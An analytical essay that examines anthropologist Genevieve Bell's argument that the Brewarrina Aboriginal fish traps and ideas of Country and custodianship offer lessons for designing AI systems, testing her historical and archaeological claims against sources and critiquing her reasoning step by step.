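# Genevieve Bell on Indigenous knowledge and Country as models for thinking about AI systems

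## Who Genevieve Bell is, and what cybernetics and Country mean

Genevieve Bell is an Australian anthropologist who argues that people building artificial intelligence should learn from a set of stone fish traps. Aboriginal people built the traps in the Barwon River at Brewarrina, New South Wales, and kept them working for generations. In *Touching the future* (2021), Bell calls them "a powerful way of framing how current technological systems should and could unfold". The traps lasted because people knew the river and its fish and were willing to do the upkeep, and Bell admires this more than the stonework.

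Bell's argument draws on cybernetics and Country. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Researchers in the United States founded it in the 1940s, and Bell has spent much of the past decade trying to revive it. In Aboriginal English, Country means land, water, sky, living things, ancestors and law taken together. People belong to Country and have duties to it.

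### Bell's career

Bell spent part of her childhood in Melbourne and Canberra and part in Aboriginal communities in central and northern Australia, where her mother, the anthropologist Diane Bell, did fieldwork. On a 2022 episode of Intel's podcast *What that Means*, she described growing up around the tensions between traditional owners and colonial power, and said she did not want to "keep reproducing the world that I grew up in". Bell is not Aboriginal. Her doctorate, finished at Stanford in 1998, was about a boarding school for Native American children in Pennsylvania.

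Bell went from Stanford to the chipmaker Intel. She told Alice Gibb of the advisory firm Brunswick that the job came about because a man in a Palo Alto bar asked what an anthropologist was and, on hearing that anthropologists study people, asked why. According to *Distinguished Professor Genevieve Bell*, from the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU), she spent 18 years helping to guide Intel's products before moving to ANU, in Canberra. In September 2017 she set up the 3A Institute there with Data61, the data-science arm of Australia's national research agency, CSIRO. The three As are autonomy, agency and assurance. The institute aimed to build a new branch of engineering for managing AI's effects on people. It focused mainly on cyber-physical systems, which sense their surroundings, infer something from the data and act on the physical world. Examples include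 self-driving cars and lifts that automatically select where to wait.

The School of Cybernetics followed in 2021. According to the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation, Bell directed it until 2023 and then served as ANU's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, from 1 January 2024 to September 2025. When Bell resigned, the chancellor, Julie Bishop, told staff that Bell would take leave and later return to the School (*Message from the Chancellor*, 2025). In April 2026 the university confirmed to Future Campus that Bell was still a distinguished professor there, on study leave (*The Week That Was*, 2026).

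Bell made her main statements about AI and Aboriginal systems before she became vice-chancellor. They run from a 2018 lecture on decolonising AI, which means questioning the assumption that AI has one origin and one set of values, and making room for others, to interviews from about 2023. *Australia's Brewarrina fish traps may be the oldest human construction* (Global Voices, July 2026) still draws on a 2020 seminar for Bell's view of the fish traps.

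### Cybernetics, feedback and circular causality

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" and used it in the title of a 1948 book. He defined the field, in the wording Bell quotes, as "the scientific study of control and communication in the animal and the machine". The name comes from *kybernetes*, Greek for helmsman, and steering a boat illustrates this kind of control. When wind and current push the boat off course, the helmsman sees the drift, turns the wheel, watches how the boat responds, and uses that response to decide the next turn.

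This return of a system's output as an input is called feedback. A household thermostat does the same thing automatically. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, its sensor detects the gap and the thermostat turns the heater on. The heater warms the air around the sensor, and at 20 degrees the thermostat turns the heater off. When the room cools, the cycle restarts. A timer that ran the heater for an hour every evening would have no feedback, so it would keep heating the room through a warm spell.

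The thermostat also shows what cyberneticians mean by circular causality. The heater determines the room's temperature, which in turn determines what the heater does, so there is little point in asking which is the cause. On the Intel podcast, Bell said that every piece of a system has a reciprocal relationship with other pieces, and that anyone who studies one piece alone will miss the consequences for the rest.

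People make this two-part system more complicated. Suppose someone feels stuffy and opens a window near the sensor. The sensor detects cold air, the heater runs harder, and the room gets stuffier away from the window, so someone opens a second one. An engineer who tested only the thermostat would find no fault, because the problem comes from how the people, the thermostat and the heater affect one another.

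Bell treats this widening step as the main point of cybernetics. In her reading, technology, people and the environment form one system, and a designer who leaves any of them out has misdescribed what is being designed. Her example is a "smart city" that times its traffic lights to keep cars moving. Traffic flows best when pedestrian crossings are few and short, so drivers save time while people who walk slowly, push prams or drag suitcases lose it. The software may be working exactly as its makers intended, and somebody had decided whose journeys counted before any sensors were installed.

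When the podcast's host asked about implanted technology and who controls whom, Bell distinguished two senses of "control". One is being in charge of everything. The other, which is Wiener's as she understands him, is being able to see how a process is unfolding, having points at which to intervene, and having some idea of what will happen if one does. She added that being in control may come down to being able to say no. This second sense fits the helmsman, who steers but cannot control the wind. Bell does not always keep to it. A few minutes earlier she had summed up the founders' aim as "we should manage the machines, not let the machines manage us", which sounds much more like being in charge.

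The three-part system of technology, people and environment is best taken as Bell's version of cybernetics, developed from Wiener's. It is debatable how much of it was present in the cybernetics of the 1940s, and Bell's own history suggests that the environment was added late. Wiener's definition covers animals and machines. *Touching the future* describes early participants who worried about how to fit in humans and culture "and even the environment", and who failed to foresee how much energy computers would use. The ecological emphasis grew with a later generation, around Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a compendium of the 1960s and 1970s. In *Why we need a cybernetic future*, Bell explicitly proposes to reinterpret Wiener's notion for the present century "for all its madness".

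### From the Macy Conferences to Dartmouth

Bell tells the history of AI through two meetings. The first was the Macy Conferences on cybernetics, a series of ten held in New York from 1946 to 1953. Bell gives much of the credit for them to two anthropologists, Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Mathematicians and physicists met with psychiatrists, philosophers and anthropologists to discuss topics including memory, childhood learning, linguistics and the consciousness of octopuses. The war had just ended and the participants had seen what the atomic bomb could do. In Bell's account, they wanted whatever came next to be more deliberate. Many years later, Mead remembered the series as the most interesting conference she had ever attended, "because nobody knew how to manage this thing yet".

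The second meeting was the Dartmouth Summer Research Project of 1956, in New Hampshire, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester organised it with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. They based their proposal on the conjecture that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected to get through much of the agenda within a decade.

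Bell thinks a good deal was lost between cybernetics and the Dartmouth group's work. *Why we need a cybernetic future* identifies the missing ideas as dynamic systems that include people and ecology along with technology, feedback, and the need for people to examine critically the world they are making. Bell writes that the Dartmouth group had fewer voices and fewer questions because it seemed to know the answer already, which was to build a machine that thinks like a human.

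The break looks less clean on Bell's own evidence. Shannon took part in both the Macy and Dartmouth conversations. The proposed guest list for Dartmouth ran from mathematics to philosophy and psychology, and Bell grants that it was interdisciplinary by the standards of the 1950s. The Macy participants kept asking whether human thought was a kind of system that a computer might one day match, which is most of the Dartmouth question. Feedback in the technical sense also remained part of AI. Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly measuring its errors and using them to adjust it, a procedure Wiener would have recognised. If Bell is right that something dropped out, it must be feedback on a larger scale, between the machines and the people who live with them.

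Bell gave the sharpest version of the story on the podcast, where she said one could say "somewhat flippantly" that the AI conversation was basically cybernetics with the people and the environment removed, because those were the messy part. She withdrew the remark almost at once, saying that it did nobody justice and that she would not want to make it a serious argument. She did stand by a milder claim, that AI researchers talked about having machines simulate humans, and not necessarily about what it means for the human still to be there.

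It seems fair to read Bell as making the milder claim, although she has come close to making the stronger one seriously. She told Gibb that the field had moved from complex systems of humans and technology to simply making the machine simulate the brain, and that "something got lost in that moment". She added that breaking intelligence into pieces small enough for a machine makes people careless about how the pieces fit back together, as if they discussed food by listing ingredients and never mentioned the dish.

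### Country and custodianship

Country, with a capital C, is harder for outsiders to define than cybernetics. Angie Abdilla, a Palawa woman (the Palawa are Aboriginal people of Tasmania) and a professor at the School of Cybernetics, explains it through astronomy. In *Meditation on Country*, she says that nobody can understand Indigenous knowledge of the sky without a relationship to earth and water, because "country is those three elements combined". Her example is the dark emu, a figure that Aboriginal observers find in the dark space between the stars. Someone who looks only at the points of light in the same patch of sky would not see it.

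Country also includes the kinship that connects people, plants, animals and other things, as well as law. Abdilla describes cultural protocols, the rules for how to behave in a place or with a piece of knowledge, as law in its active form: "It's how you do."

The affinity with Bell's cybernetics is plain enough. Both put relationships before components, and both refuse to treat people and their surroundings separately. Abdilla even says that "our old people" designed systems able to regulate how humans and the environment connect, a sentence that could have come from a Macy transcript. (Abdilla works in the school Bell founded, so the shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the two traditions arrived separately at one idea.)

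Cybernetic systems and Country differ in at least two ways that matter for Bell's argument. First, a cybernetician chooses a system's boundaries. Bell advises leaders to ask where a system's edges are and where they have leverage over it, and a leader with a different problem could draw the edges elsewhere. People do not draw the edges of Country to suit a problem. They belong to a particular Country, and that belonging carries duties. Second, a thermostat's purpose comes from outside the feedback loop, while Country has law within it. Someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and feedback theory provides no way to judge whether 20 was a good choice. Abdilla makes the same point about ethics, which are part of an Indigenous system rather than a layer added at the end.

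Those duties are called custodianship, an inherited responsibility for looking after a place and its knowledge, as distinct from owning it as property. The owner of a paddock may sell it or let it go to weeds, but a custodian has obligations to the place that came from earlier generations and will pass to later ones. Aboriginal people also claim to own land, and Bell writes of "traditional owners and custodians" together. In *After the Pandemic*, a lecture to Australian public servants, Bell (2021) also quotes the phrase "always was, always will be" as a way of thinking about the future that makes clear "both persistence and responsibility". The phrase does convey both, but it is also a claim to ownership, since the slogan chanted at land rights marches ends with the words "Aboriginal land".

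"Indigenous knowledge" refers to the knowledge of many peoples, not a single doctrine. Aboriginal Australia consists of many nations, each with its own Country and law, such as the Ngemba at Brewarrina and the Ngunnawal and Ngambri around Canberra. Torres Strait Islanders are also Indigenous Australians, but they are not Aboriginal. Abdilla speaks of protocols for moving through different Countries, so what is proper in one place may not be proper in another.

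Particular people also hold particular knowledge, and they decide when to pass it on. Abdilla recalls an uncle who taught her, a little at a time over many years, about pattern thinking, the ability to see how things are related. A general summary of "what Indigenous people know" leaves out who holds the knowledge and how and when they pass it on. University of Melbourne researchers similarly warn in Pursuit's *AI is distorting archaeology and flattening Indigenous Knowledge* (2026) that AI can strip such knowledge of context, consent and community control.

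Bell is mostly careful here. She writes that the fish traps lie on the lands of the Ngemba people, and that several Aboriginal nations gathered there for ceremony and to share what they knew. In the lecture to public servants, though, she attributes a single view of the future to "Australia's First Nations people", and her only evidence is the slogan.

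## The Brewarrina fish traps: what Bell says and what the evidence shows

Bell first saw the traps in a news photograph from the late 1800s, which showed long lines of stones curving across a fast river. When she visited in December 2018, the Barwon was in drought. Bell describes slow, brackish water full of bright green weed, hardly any signs, and a modern concrete weir with the surviving arcs of stone stretching downstream from it. The size of the place still impressed her. She wondered where all the rocks had come from, and why the history of Australian engineering she learned at school had left out the traps.

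Standing on the bank, Bell came to think that the stones mattered less than "the system those traps create" and the larger systems around it. She means the people who understood the river and its fish, built and upgraded the walls over generations, and gathered there from several nations. Her claim is about upkeep and organisation, so testing it requires asking how people ran the traps as well as how they built them.

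### How the traps work

Brewarrina is one of the few places where the Barwon crosses bedrock. A sandstone bar lies across the channel, and the river drops some 3.4 metres over about 400 metres in a series of low rapids. The traps, which the Ngemba call the Ngunnhu, filled most of this stretch from bank to bank and once had about 1.8 kilometres of wall.

The fullest early description of the traps is in *Notes on the Aborigines of New South Wales* (Mathews, 1907). Mathews, a surveyor, mapped the best-preserved part in 1901 and relied heavily on what Aboriginal people told him. He explains that the builders rolled the largest stones into place as a base and carried smaller ones to lay on top. The walls tapered upwards and had no mortar. Many stones were laid lengthwise across the wall, which bound the layers together, and the curved walls faced upstream so that they acted as arches against the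 current. The pens ranged in size from a plunge bath to a small pond, and neighbouring pens shared walls.

A catch began when the river rose. *A Great Aboriginal Work*, a newspaper article by J.M. reprinted in 1913, says that fish set off upstream at the first fresh water. Outlying walls guided them into pens that were open downstream and closed at the upper end. People then blocked the opening with a few rocks and took the fish by hand, spear or net. Kutay's *Cooling and Energy Saving* (2024) explains that they also tossed fish into smaller ponds to store until needed. The most prized catch was Murray cod, some of which weighed over 100 pounds (45 kilograms).

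The river's level varies so much that a single row of pens would have been useless for much of the year. Monica Tan's 2015 *Guardian* report, *The fish traps at Brewarrina are extraordinary and ancient structures* (republished by ICSF, an organisation supporting small-scale fishers), describes pen walls of different heights for different water levels. Kutay adds that the pens in the main flow worked when the river was low and those higher up the banks worked in floods.

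It is less clear whether the pens also caught fish heading downstream. Global Voices quotes the archaeologists Claire Smith, Gary Jackson and Jordan Ralph, who write that the gates worked in both directions. *Brewarrina Fish Traps*, by MPRA, the peak Aboriginal body for western New South Wales, mentions fish travelling downstream in one paragraph and upstream in the next. The step-by-step accounts by J.M. and Kutay cover only the upstream run. Mathews records that people made the opening in different parts of a wall depending on where a school was approaching, so reversing a pen may not have been difficult.

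According to Mathews, each division of the tribe, and each family within it, had its own part of the fishery, and every pen had a name (he printed 18 of the names). Builders had to leave a waterway open so that fish could reach the families upstream, and they put it where the riverbed was too uneven to build on. People believed that spirits living in a rock on the northern shore would cause an accident or sickness to any stranger who interfered with the pens. As late as the 1920s, members of other groups asked a Ngemba elder for permission before fishing.

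### Whether the traps are a cybernetic system

Bell's essay calls the traps a technical system. It discusses Wiener and the Macy Conferences before turning to the traps, but does not call the traps cybernetic. Others come closer to doing so. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *The new cybernetics* presents the traps as a forerunner of the cyber-physical systems the School studies. In *Indigenous Water Engineering and Aquaculture Systems in Australia*, Daniell and Moggridge (2024) write of "a holistic and cybernetic approach" to governance that draws on such sites. They thank Bell among those who gave advice, review or research support, so their view is not independent of hers.

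The label means little unless the traps involved feedback, where the results of people's work changed what they did next. The most promising candidate is a loop in which the river affects the catch, the catch influences repairs and the rules of use, and these affect the next catch.

| Link in the loop | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A rising river brings fish to the pens | J.M. describes it; Kutay describes the upstream run | Documented |
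| People place the openings to suit the fish | Mathews records it | Documented |
| Floods shift stones out of the walls | J.M. records it | Documented |
| A broken pen catches fewer fish | Follows from how a pen works | Inferred |
| People repair the walls when the river is low | Daniell and Moggridge describe it | Documented |
| A poor catch leads people to change the rules | No direct account | Inferred |

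The evidence supports the repair part of the loop well. A wall's condition depends partly on earlier work. People see a gap and replace the stone, and the pen holds fish when the river next rises. This is the helmsman's correction, carried out over a season. In 1912 Aboriginal people from the local mission were still replacing fallen rocks and diverting the current to cut away silt.

There is also some evidence of what happened when people stopped. In 1848 a government official, W. C. Mayne, heard from men who had lived nearby for years that even the heaviest floods did not move the stones. J.M. writes that big rises did displace them and that, after about 1899, people often left them where they lay. One way to reconcile the two is that in the 1840s somebody was putting the stones back. (J.M. puts the neglect down to Aboriginal people becoming more like "white fellers". He does not mention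 that the authorities had moved many of them to a mission miles from the traps.)

Moving a trap's opening towards an approaching school of fish takes skill, but it is not strictly feedback, because the trap did not determine where the fish were.

The claim that the Ngemba regulated a fish population depends most on whether they adjusted their rules in response to their catch, and the evidence for this link is the weakest. Mathews says the waterway was left open to supply the families upstream, while Kutay says this prevented overfishing. It could have done both, and an arrangement made for fairness may protect fish unintentionally. There are stronger hints of deliberate conservation elsewhere in the Murray–Darling river system. *An archaeological example of Aboriginal management of a hydro-ecological system* (Westell, Roberts and McCullough 2023) cites the writer Mary Gilmore's recollections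 of traps that let young fish through and of sanctuaries where nobody fished. These recollections make similar management at Brewarrina more likely, but they are not evidence from Brewarrina. The large gatherings there would have given people a chance to compare catches and adjust the rules, but a surveyor who arrived in 1901, after decades of disruption, was unlikely to see them do it.

Even with every link in place, the label "cybernetic" would also fit almost any resource that people manage well, because managing something well largely consists of noticing results and responding to them. A grazier who checks the fences after a flood and mends the broken ones is in a feedback loop with the fences, and so is a village that clears its irrigation ditch when the water slows. The traps are also not a cyber-physical system by the School's own definition, because people did the sensing and inferring,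 not the stones.

The label's one use is to make engineers look at the people as well as the walls, which is mostly what Bell wants. But it leaves out what seems most unusual about Brewarrina: families held named pens, builders kept a passage open for people upstream, and several nations shared the fishery under one body of law. "A shared fishery with strong rules and constant repair" would probably be a better description, though a duller one.

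### How old the traps are

Bell presents the traps' age as an open debate, with 4,000, 10,000 and 40,000 years all proposed. The School is less cautious and refers to "35,000-year-old" fish traps, examples of which can still be seen in places like Brewarrina. The figure might apply to fish traps as a type, but most readers will take it as the age of the Brewarrina traps. Daniell and Moggridge, citing a Ngemba community body, report a belief that the traps are over 40,000 years old.

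No physical evidence supports a figure that high. Duncan Wright, an archaeologist at ANU, told Tan that the traps had no reliable radiocarbon date, and that he knew of no fish trap anywhere that went back 40,000 years. Other traps in New South Wales appeared to date from the past 3,000 years, most of them from the past 1,000. He thought the Brewarrina traps were probably part of the same development, though without an exact date they could be older.

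In *Baiame's ngunnhu*, Stocks estimates the traps' age at about 3,000 years, citing a 1994 conservation plan by Jeanette Hope, Gary Vines and colleagues. The estimate seems to be based on the river's history. The traps would have been practical only if the water was often low, and evidence from the lower Darling, downstream, points to two long periods of low flow in the past 50,000 years. One lasted from about 15,000 to 9,000 years ago, and the other began about 3,000 years ago and continues today. If the Barwon behaved the same way, Bell's figure of 10,000 years falls in the earlier period, while 4,000 and 40,000 fall outside both periods. But nobody knows whether it did, so 3,000 years is an informed guess about when the traps would have been useful.

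Dating the traps directly is difficult. Radiocarbon dating needs something that was once alive, and the stones are far older than any wall. People also kept rebuilding the walls in a moving river, so the age of one pen might be a poor guide to the age of the rest. Westell and colleagues say that the age of Australian fish traps is largely unknown and that only a few studies have dated any. Some are certainly old. Daniell and Moggridge cite a radiocarbon age of at least 6,600 years for the eel-trapping system at Budj Bim in Victoria. At Brewarrina the position has not changed since Wright spoke to Tan, and Global Voices still described the age as unverified in July 2026.

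The oldest Aboriginal people in the district answered J.M. differently, saying that the traps "were always there" and had been history even to their great-grandfathers.

Most of Bell's point would hold even if the traps were much younger. If they were 1,000 years old, about 40 generations, at 25 years each, would still have had to learn the river, teach the next generation and put the stones back. Wright similarly remarks that an age of even 1,000 years would not lessen the traps' importance as an example of Aboriginal innovation. But Bell's claim that they are one of the oldest known technical systems humans have built would not hold, because even at 3,000 years old they would be younger than the pyramids. Her phrase "thousands of years in the making" would be accurate at 3,000 years but not at 1,000.

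Another problem with the School's invitation to imagine a system "designed to last tens of thousands of years" is that long survival does not show that the builders designed for it. They may have built walls to withstand the next flood, and each generation may then have decided to keep them. Bell's emphasis on continuous effort fits that history better than the School's emphasis on design. But the detailed descriptions of repairs come from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that people were also making them thousands of years ago.

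### Baiame and the *Dark Emu* dispute

In the Ngemba account, the traps began with a drought that dried up the deep waterhole at Brewarrina and left the people facing famine. Baiame, an ancestral being, threw his net across the empty riverbed, and his sons Booma-ooma-nowi and Ghinda-inda-mui built the traps from stone in the pattern of the net. Baiame taught the men to call rain with dance and song. When the river filled and fish poured in, he showed the people how to use and maintain the traps. He made the Ngemba their custodians and told them to share the traps with neighbouring peoples. In the version Tan reports, he also allotted the traps to particular families.

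Bell mentions Baiame in a single sentence, saying that he revealed the pattern to his sons, and then credits the system to knowledge that people accumulated about water and fish. Her version is closer to a long engineering project in which people learned as they went, whereas in the Ngemba account the design, the duty of upkeep and the obligation to share all come from Baiame. The Ngemba account does support her point that the rules were part of the traps from the beginning, perhaps more strongly than she noticed.

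The anthropologist Peter Sutton has emphasised the difference between what ancestral beings made and what people made, but he was criticising Bruce Pascoe, not Bell. Pascoe's bestseller *Dark Emu* (2014) argues that Aboriginal people were farmers before colonisation, and uses Brewarrina as an example of aquaculture. Sutton and the archaeologist Keryn Walshe replied in *Farmers or Hunter-gatherers?* (2021). A review of their book in The Conversation quotes Sutton's objection that people did not claim the traps as ingenious human works, but regarded them as "put there in the Dreaming, by Dreamings". The Dreaming is the creative time in which ancestral beings, also called Dreamings, formed the land and its law. If Sutton is right, praising the traps as Aboriginal engineering gives them a meaning that their custodians did not.

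The review also includes a reply that Sutton and Walshe accept: people modified what they found, so both explanations can be true. At least some Aboriginal people have also claimed the traps as human work. A. W. Mullen, who surveyed the traps in 1906, wrote of an Aboriginal man, by then dead, who had helped keep them in repair for years and told younger people that Aboriginal people had built them. More than a century later, in The Western Herald's *Discovering the ancient past at Brewarrina*, Bradley Hardy, a guide at the local Aboriginal museum, asks visitors to picture "our ancestors constructing the fish traps". Sutton's sentence is therefore too sweeping, though it is a fair warning to anyone who retells the story without Baiame.

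Walshe also complains that Pascoe presents local exceptions as the norm. Bennetts, in *Contested grounds*, another review of the book, gives Brewarrina as an example, saying the traps were complex but exceptional in scale. Fish traps themselves were common. The Conversation's *Aboriginal people have spent centuries building in the Darling River* describes stone, wood and earth traps that the Barkandji people built downstream, and Kutay cites a 2011 survey that found 179 traps and weirs in Queensland. *Indigenous fish traps and fish weirs on the Darling (Baaka) River* (Martin, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) identifies Brewarrina's as the largest and best-documented stone traps in the Murray–Darling Basin. The complaint does little to weaken Bell's argument, since she presents the traps as the largest of their kind. Her argument also doesn't depend on the traps being farms, because it is about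 maintenance and shared knowledge, which hunter-gatherers can have too.

### Damage, and whether people still fish there

Settlers had occupied land at the traps by 1839, and about twenty years of violence followed. Drovers used the rock bar as a crossing and watering place. In 1848 Mayne recommended reserving the area for Aboriginal people, but nothing came of it. Settlers and officials broke up the large gatherings and separated families among pastoral stations. According to Stocks, people last fully used and regularly maintained the traps in the 1850s or 1860s.

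Settlers began removing stones from the traps at about the same time. The paddle steamer *Gemini* reached Brewarrina in 1859, and its captain reported that a passage through the rocks would be easy to make. Settlers cleared one, and also took stone for a ford, for building foundations and later for roads. In 1886 the authorities moved Aboriginal residents to a mission about ten miles from town and forbade them to speak their language or eat their traditional foods there. Feli McHughes, a Ngemba man, told Tan that people at the mission "weren't allowed to come here and get fish from these traps".

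A concrete weir, opened in August 1971, then changed the river, though Current Conservation's *Crisis on the Darling* dates it to the early twentieth century. Its builders destroyed what remained of the uppermost set of traps, while an Aboriginal man named Cassidy Samuels chained himself to the safety nets in protest. The weir shifted the low-water flow from the southern side of the river to the northern, and silt buried some of the pens. According to the NSW Government, the weir also stopped fish from migrating upstream except when floods covered it. The government later added a new fishway on the upstream side, clear of the traps. Tan cites a report for a state rivers commission, which found that the town did not need the weir for a secure water supply.

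By the early 1990s, about 750 metres of the original 1.8 kilometres of wall survived in some form, but only 5 per cent of the system was substantially intact.

Sources disagree about whether the traps are still used. Stocks says they are not, and the School says they were in continuous use until the 1930s. Bell writes that local Aboriginal people still fish there when they can, and Daniell and Moggridge also describe the site as still in use. Much of this conflict disappears if we distinguish the working fishery from fishing at the site. The fishery, in which families tended their own pens and large gatherings lived off the catch, ended in the 1850s or 1860s. Smaller groups kept parts of it going after that. By 1915 only one man, Steve Shaw, was working the traps, using an iron wheel covered in wire as a gate. The phrase "continuous use until the 1930s" therefore obscures the fishery's collapse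 some seventy years earlier.

People still fish at the site, as Bell says. Stocks is also right about the fishery, since none of the recent accounts describes anyone herding fish into the pens and closing them on the old scale. Upkeep has declined but continues. Aboriginal workers rebuilt some of the walls in 1996, and Kutay reports that Ngemba people still maintain what is left. When Tan wrote in 2015, Hardy and his colleagues were clearing rubbish and bulrushes from the traps in their spare time, and Hardy was hoping for two or three more labourers.

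## Bell's argument from the fish traps to AI, premise by premise

Bell has never set out her argument as a list of premises. She has given parts of it in lectures, an essay and interviews since 2018. Put together, they come to roughly this:

1. AI's agenda came from one time and place, so other agendas are possible.
2. AI is part of larger systems of people, energy and places.
3. Those systems should be safe, sustainable and responsible over long periods.
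4. Brewarrina shows what that takes, namely accumulated knowledge and continuous upkeep across generations.
5. So Brewarrina is a knowledge base for contemporary systems.

Bell states each of these premises in some form, but she does not say why AI systems should last a long time or why lessons from a fishery should carry over to AI.

### The five steps

The claim about AI's agenda comes from "Decolonising Artificial Intelligence?", a lecture for the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia. Bell gave it in Sydney on 12 September 2018 and, according to the University of Adelaide's *Annual Fay Gale Lecture* (2019), in Adelaide two days later. The Sydney organisers described the 1956 formulation of AI as "a product of a particular time and place" (UNSW Centre for Ideas, *Fay Gale Lecture*, 2018). In *Fay Gale Memorial Lecture* (2018), Bell used decolonisation to disrupt that agenda and look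 for other ancestries and ways of knowing. She had not yet visited Brewarrina, and this step in her argument doesn't depend on the fish traps.

Bell explained the method five years later, in Thriving on Overload's *Genevieve Bell on the history and relevance of Cybernetics* (2023). She says colonisers rearrange people by force, erase what was there before and impose their own order. For her, decolonising AI starts with asking who wrote the Dartmouth funding proposal, whose interests it served and what it left out. Two of the four people who wrote it worked for large companies that were building computers, and the other two were young academics looking for something to study. Bell contrasts them with Japanese mechanical doll makers and medieval Islamic engineers, who built automata for beauty, ritual or pleasure.

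Her conclusion is modest and it follows. An agenda's origins show that people chose it and could have chosen another, though not that it was mistaken. Bell went further in Seriously Social's 2020 podcast interview *Artificial Intelligence*, saying of the field since 1956 that "Nothing, in some ways, has changed". That seems true of the field's aims but not of its method. The big laboratories still have recognisably the same aims as in 1956, including machines that use language and improve themselves. But the founding conjecture called for a precise description of intelligence, whereas engineers train a language model on text rather than giving it a precise description of English. If anything, this supports Bell's conclusion, because a field that has changed its method so much could presumably change its aims too.

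The claim that AI belongs to larger systems is the safest of the five. In *Touching the future*, Bell places AI in the electrical grid, railway lines, mine sites, lift shafts and food-supply chains, where it uses "energy and effort". She told Gibb (2023) that "All of our big problems are really systems problems". That is surely too strong, but the narrower claim about AI doesn't depend on it.

Her energy figure needs updating. She cites a 2018 news feature in *Nature*, which put the electricity use of the world's data centres at more than 200 terawatt hours a year, or 1 per cent of global demand. The International Energy Agency estimated about 415 terawatt hours for 2024, or roughly 1.5 per cent. Both figures cover everything data centres do, not just AI. Bell told Thriving on Overload that people should decide what is worth automating in light of how much electricity and water there is.

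Bell often says that AI should be safe, sustainable and responsible. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Decolonizing Artificial Intelligence*, she argued in a TEDx talk in Rosario that recovering AI's other histories might make room for such AI. She is vaguer about how long the systems should last. In *The 4th Industrial Revolution*, Bell (2020) looked 30 years ahead, about one generation. In her essay a year later, she wrote of systems "decades or centuries in the making" and said that systems built to preserve a culture "feel like" the kind to invest in. She states this preference without arguing for it. One possible argument is that when people come to depend on a system as they depend on a railway, neglecting it harms people who had no say in building it. This would apply to AI in a hospital or a power grid, but hardly to an app that recommends films.

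Bell has made two versions of the argument from the Brewarrina fish traps to AI, and the earlier one is weaker. When Seriously Social's host, Ginger Gorman, asked why she used words like "sustainably" and "responsibly" about AI, Bell answered that the traps had endured for 40,000 years, stating as fact an age that no physical evidence supports. She described them as sustainable because their builders understood the river, safe for people, fish (presumably fish stocks) and the environment, and responsible because people took enough to feed those who gathered there and left the rest. She thought those attributes might be worth bringing into the present century.

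Bell probably didn't get the three words from the traps. In the Garran Oration, her 2021 lecture to public servants, she says that she founded the 3A Institute to take AI "safely, sustainably, and responsibly to scale". She founded it 15 months before she first saw the traps. If the institute used that wording from the start, the traps illustrate a goal she already had, which is weaker support than if she had discovered the goal by studying them. Long survival is also poor evidence of responsibility, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. There is little direct evidence that people at Brewarrina deliberately avoided overfishing.

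In *Touching the future*, Bell relies on work instead, saying that the system needed "concerted and continuous effort" from generations of people who learned about water and fish and were committed to continuing to "build, sustain and upgrade" it. The records of repair support this, at least for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Bell then draws her conclusion, calling the place "a knowledge base on which contemporary systems could be built". The argument is missing a premise that explains why knowing how to keep a fishery going should help anyone with AI. One premise that would work is that any system people rely on for generations needs people who understand it and have a duty to repair it, and that those people need successors. This is plausible, but it applies equally to sewers and Dutch dikes, so if there is something further to learn from Brewarrina, it is probably about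 the kind of duty involved.

### Custodianship in the argument

Maintenance is usually paid work that tends to stop when the money does, but a custodian's duty doesn't depend on a contract in that way. Bell introduces this idea through the slogan "always was, always will be", which the Garran Oration treats as a statement of persistence and responsibility. Persistence alone might describe a heap of stones in a river, but responsibility means that people also have a duty to maintain it.

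She echoes the phrase at the end of *Touching the future*, where the traps present a future "that always is and always will be". But the reader has to make the connection. The oration doesn't mention the traps, and the essay doesn't explain what a custodian owes or to whom.

Bell also does not give a worked-out theory of Country in either text. The essay refers to "culture and country" in passing, with "country" in lowercase. The oration describes many Indigenous ways of knowing as "profoundly cybernetic" but offers no example. She may think the theory is for others to give, since in 2023 she credited Abdilla and other colleagues with thinking about AI through kinship and responsibility.

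At Brewarrina, people's duties came with belonging to a place, and an AI company's staff do not belong to their product in that sense. The company could still give a named group a standing duty to look after a system, which would continue through staff changes and which nobody could drop when the product stopped making money. This would be closer to trusteeship than to custodianship, but still a stronger commitment than most software gets.

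### The six questions and the smart lift

Bell's most practical proposal is a set of six questions for people who design AI, which she presented in a TED talk, *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI* (Bell, 2020). Video Highlight's summary, which has the same title, and James's (2024) *Six ethical questions to ask when designing AI* give the same questions in the same order.

Bell's running example is a smart lift, such as one on Bligh Street in Sydney. Passengers press a button before they get in, and there are none inside. She told Seriously Social that the system tracks how everyone in the building behaves over time. If people tend to go out for coffee at 11:30, lifts are waiting for them before anyone presses a button. She likes the example partly because science fiction has no tradition of killer lifts, so people can think about it calmly.

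The right-hand column below mostly goes beyond what Bell says about the lift. She does call it partly autonomous.

| Question | What it asks | The smart lift |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far can the system act without an operator? | It decides where empty cars wait, but it cannot leave the shaft or add a floor. |
| Agency | What limits does it have, and for whom does it act? | In a fire it must stop taking ordinary calls. On other days it acts for the building's manager. |
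| Assurance | How does anyone know that it is safe, secure and lawful, and who is liable? | An inspector can test the brakes. Checking the predictions, or who sees the records of people's movements, takes other skills. |
| Interfaces | How do people and other machines deal with it? | Someone who steps into the wrong car has no button to press. A blind passenger needs a panel that speaks. |
| Indicators | What would show that it works well? | Average waiting time and power use are obvious measures. Neither would reveal that a night cleaner waits ten minutes. |
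| Intentionality | What is it for, and who decided? | Shorter queues, lower power bills and a record of who comes and goes are different purposes. |

Agency is the hardest of these to separate from the others. In Policy Forum, the 3A Institute asks whether a system will "act or exert power on behalf of others" and whether it will bear responsibility. A lift exerts some power for its owner but can't bear responsibility in any useful sense, so the second question is really about which person does.

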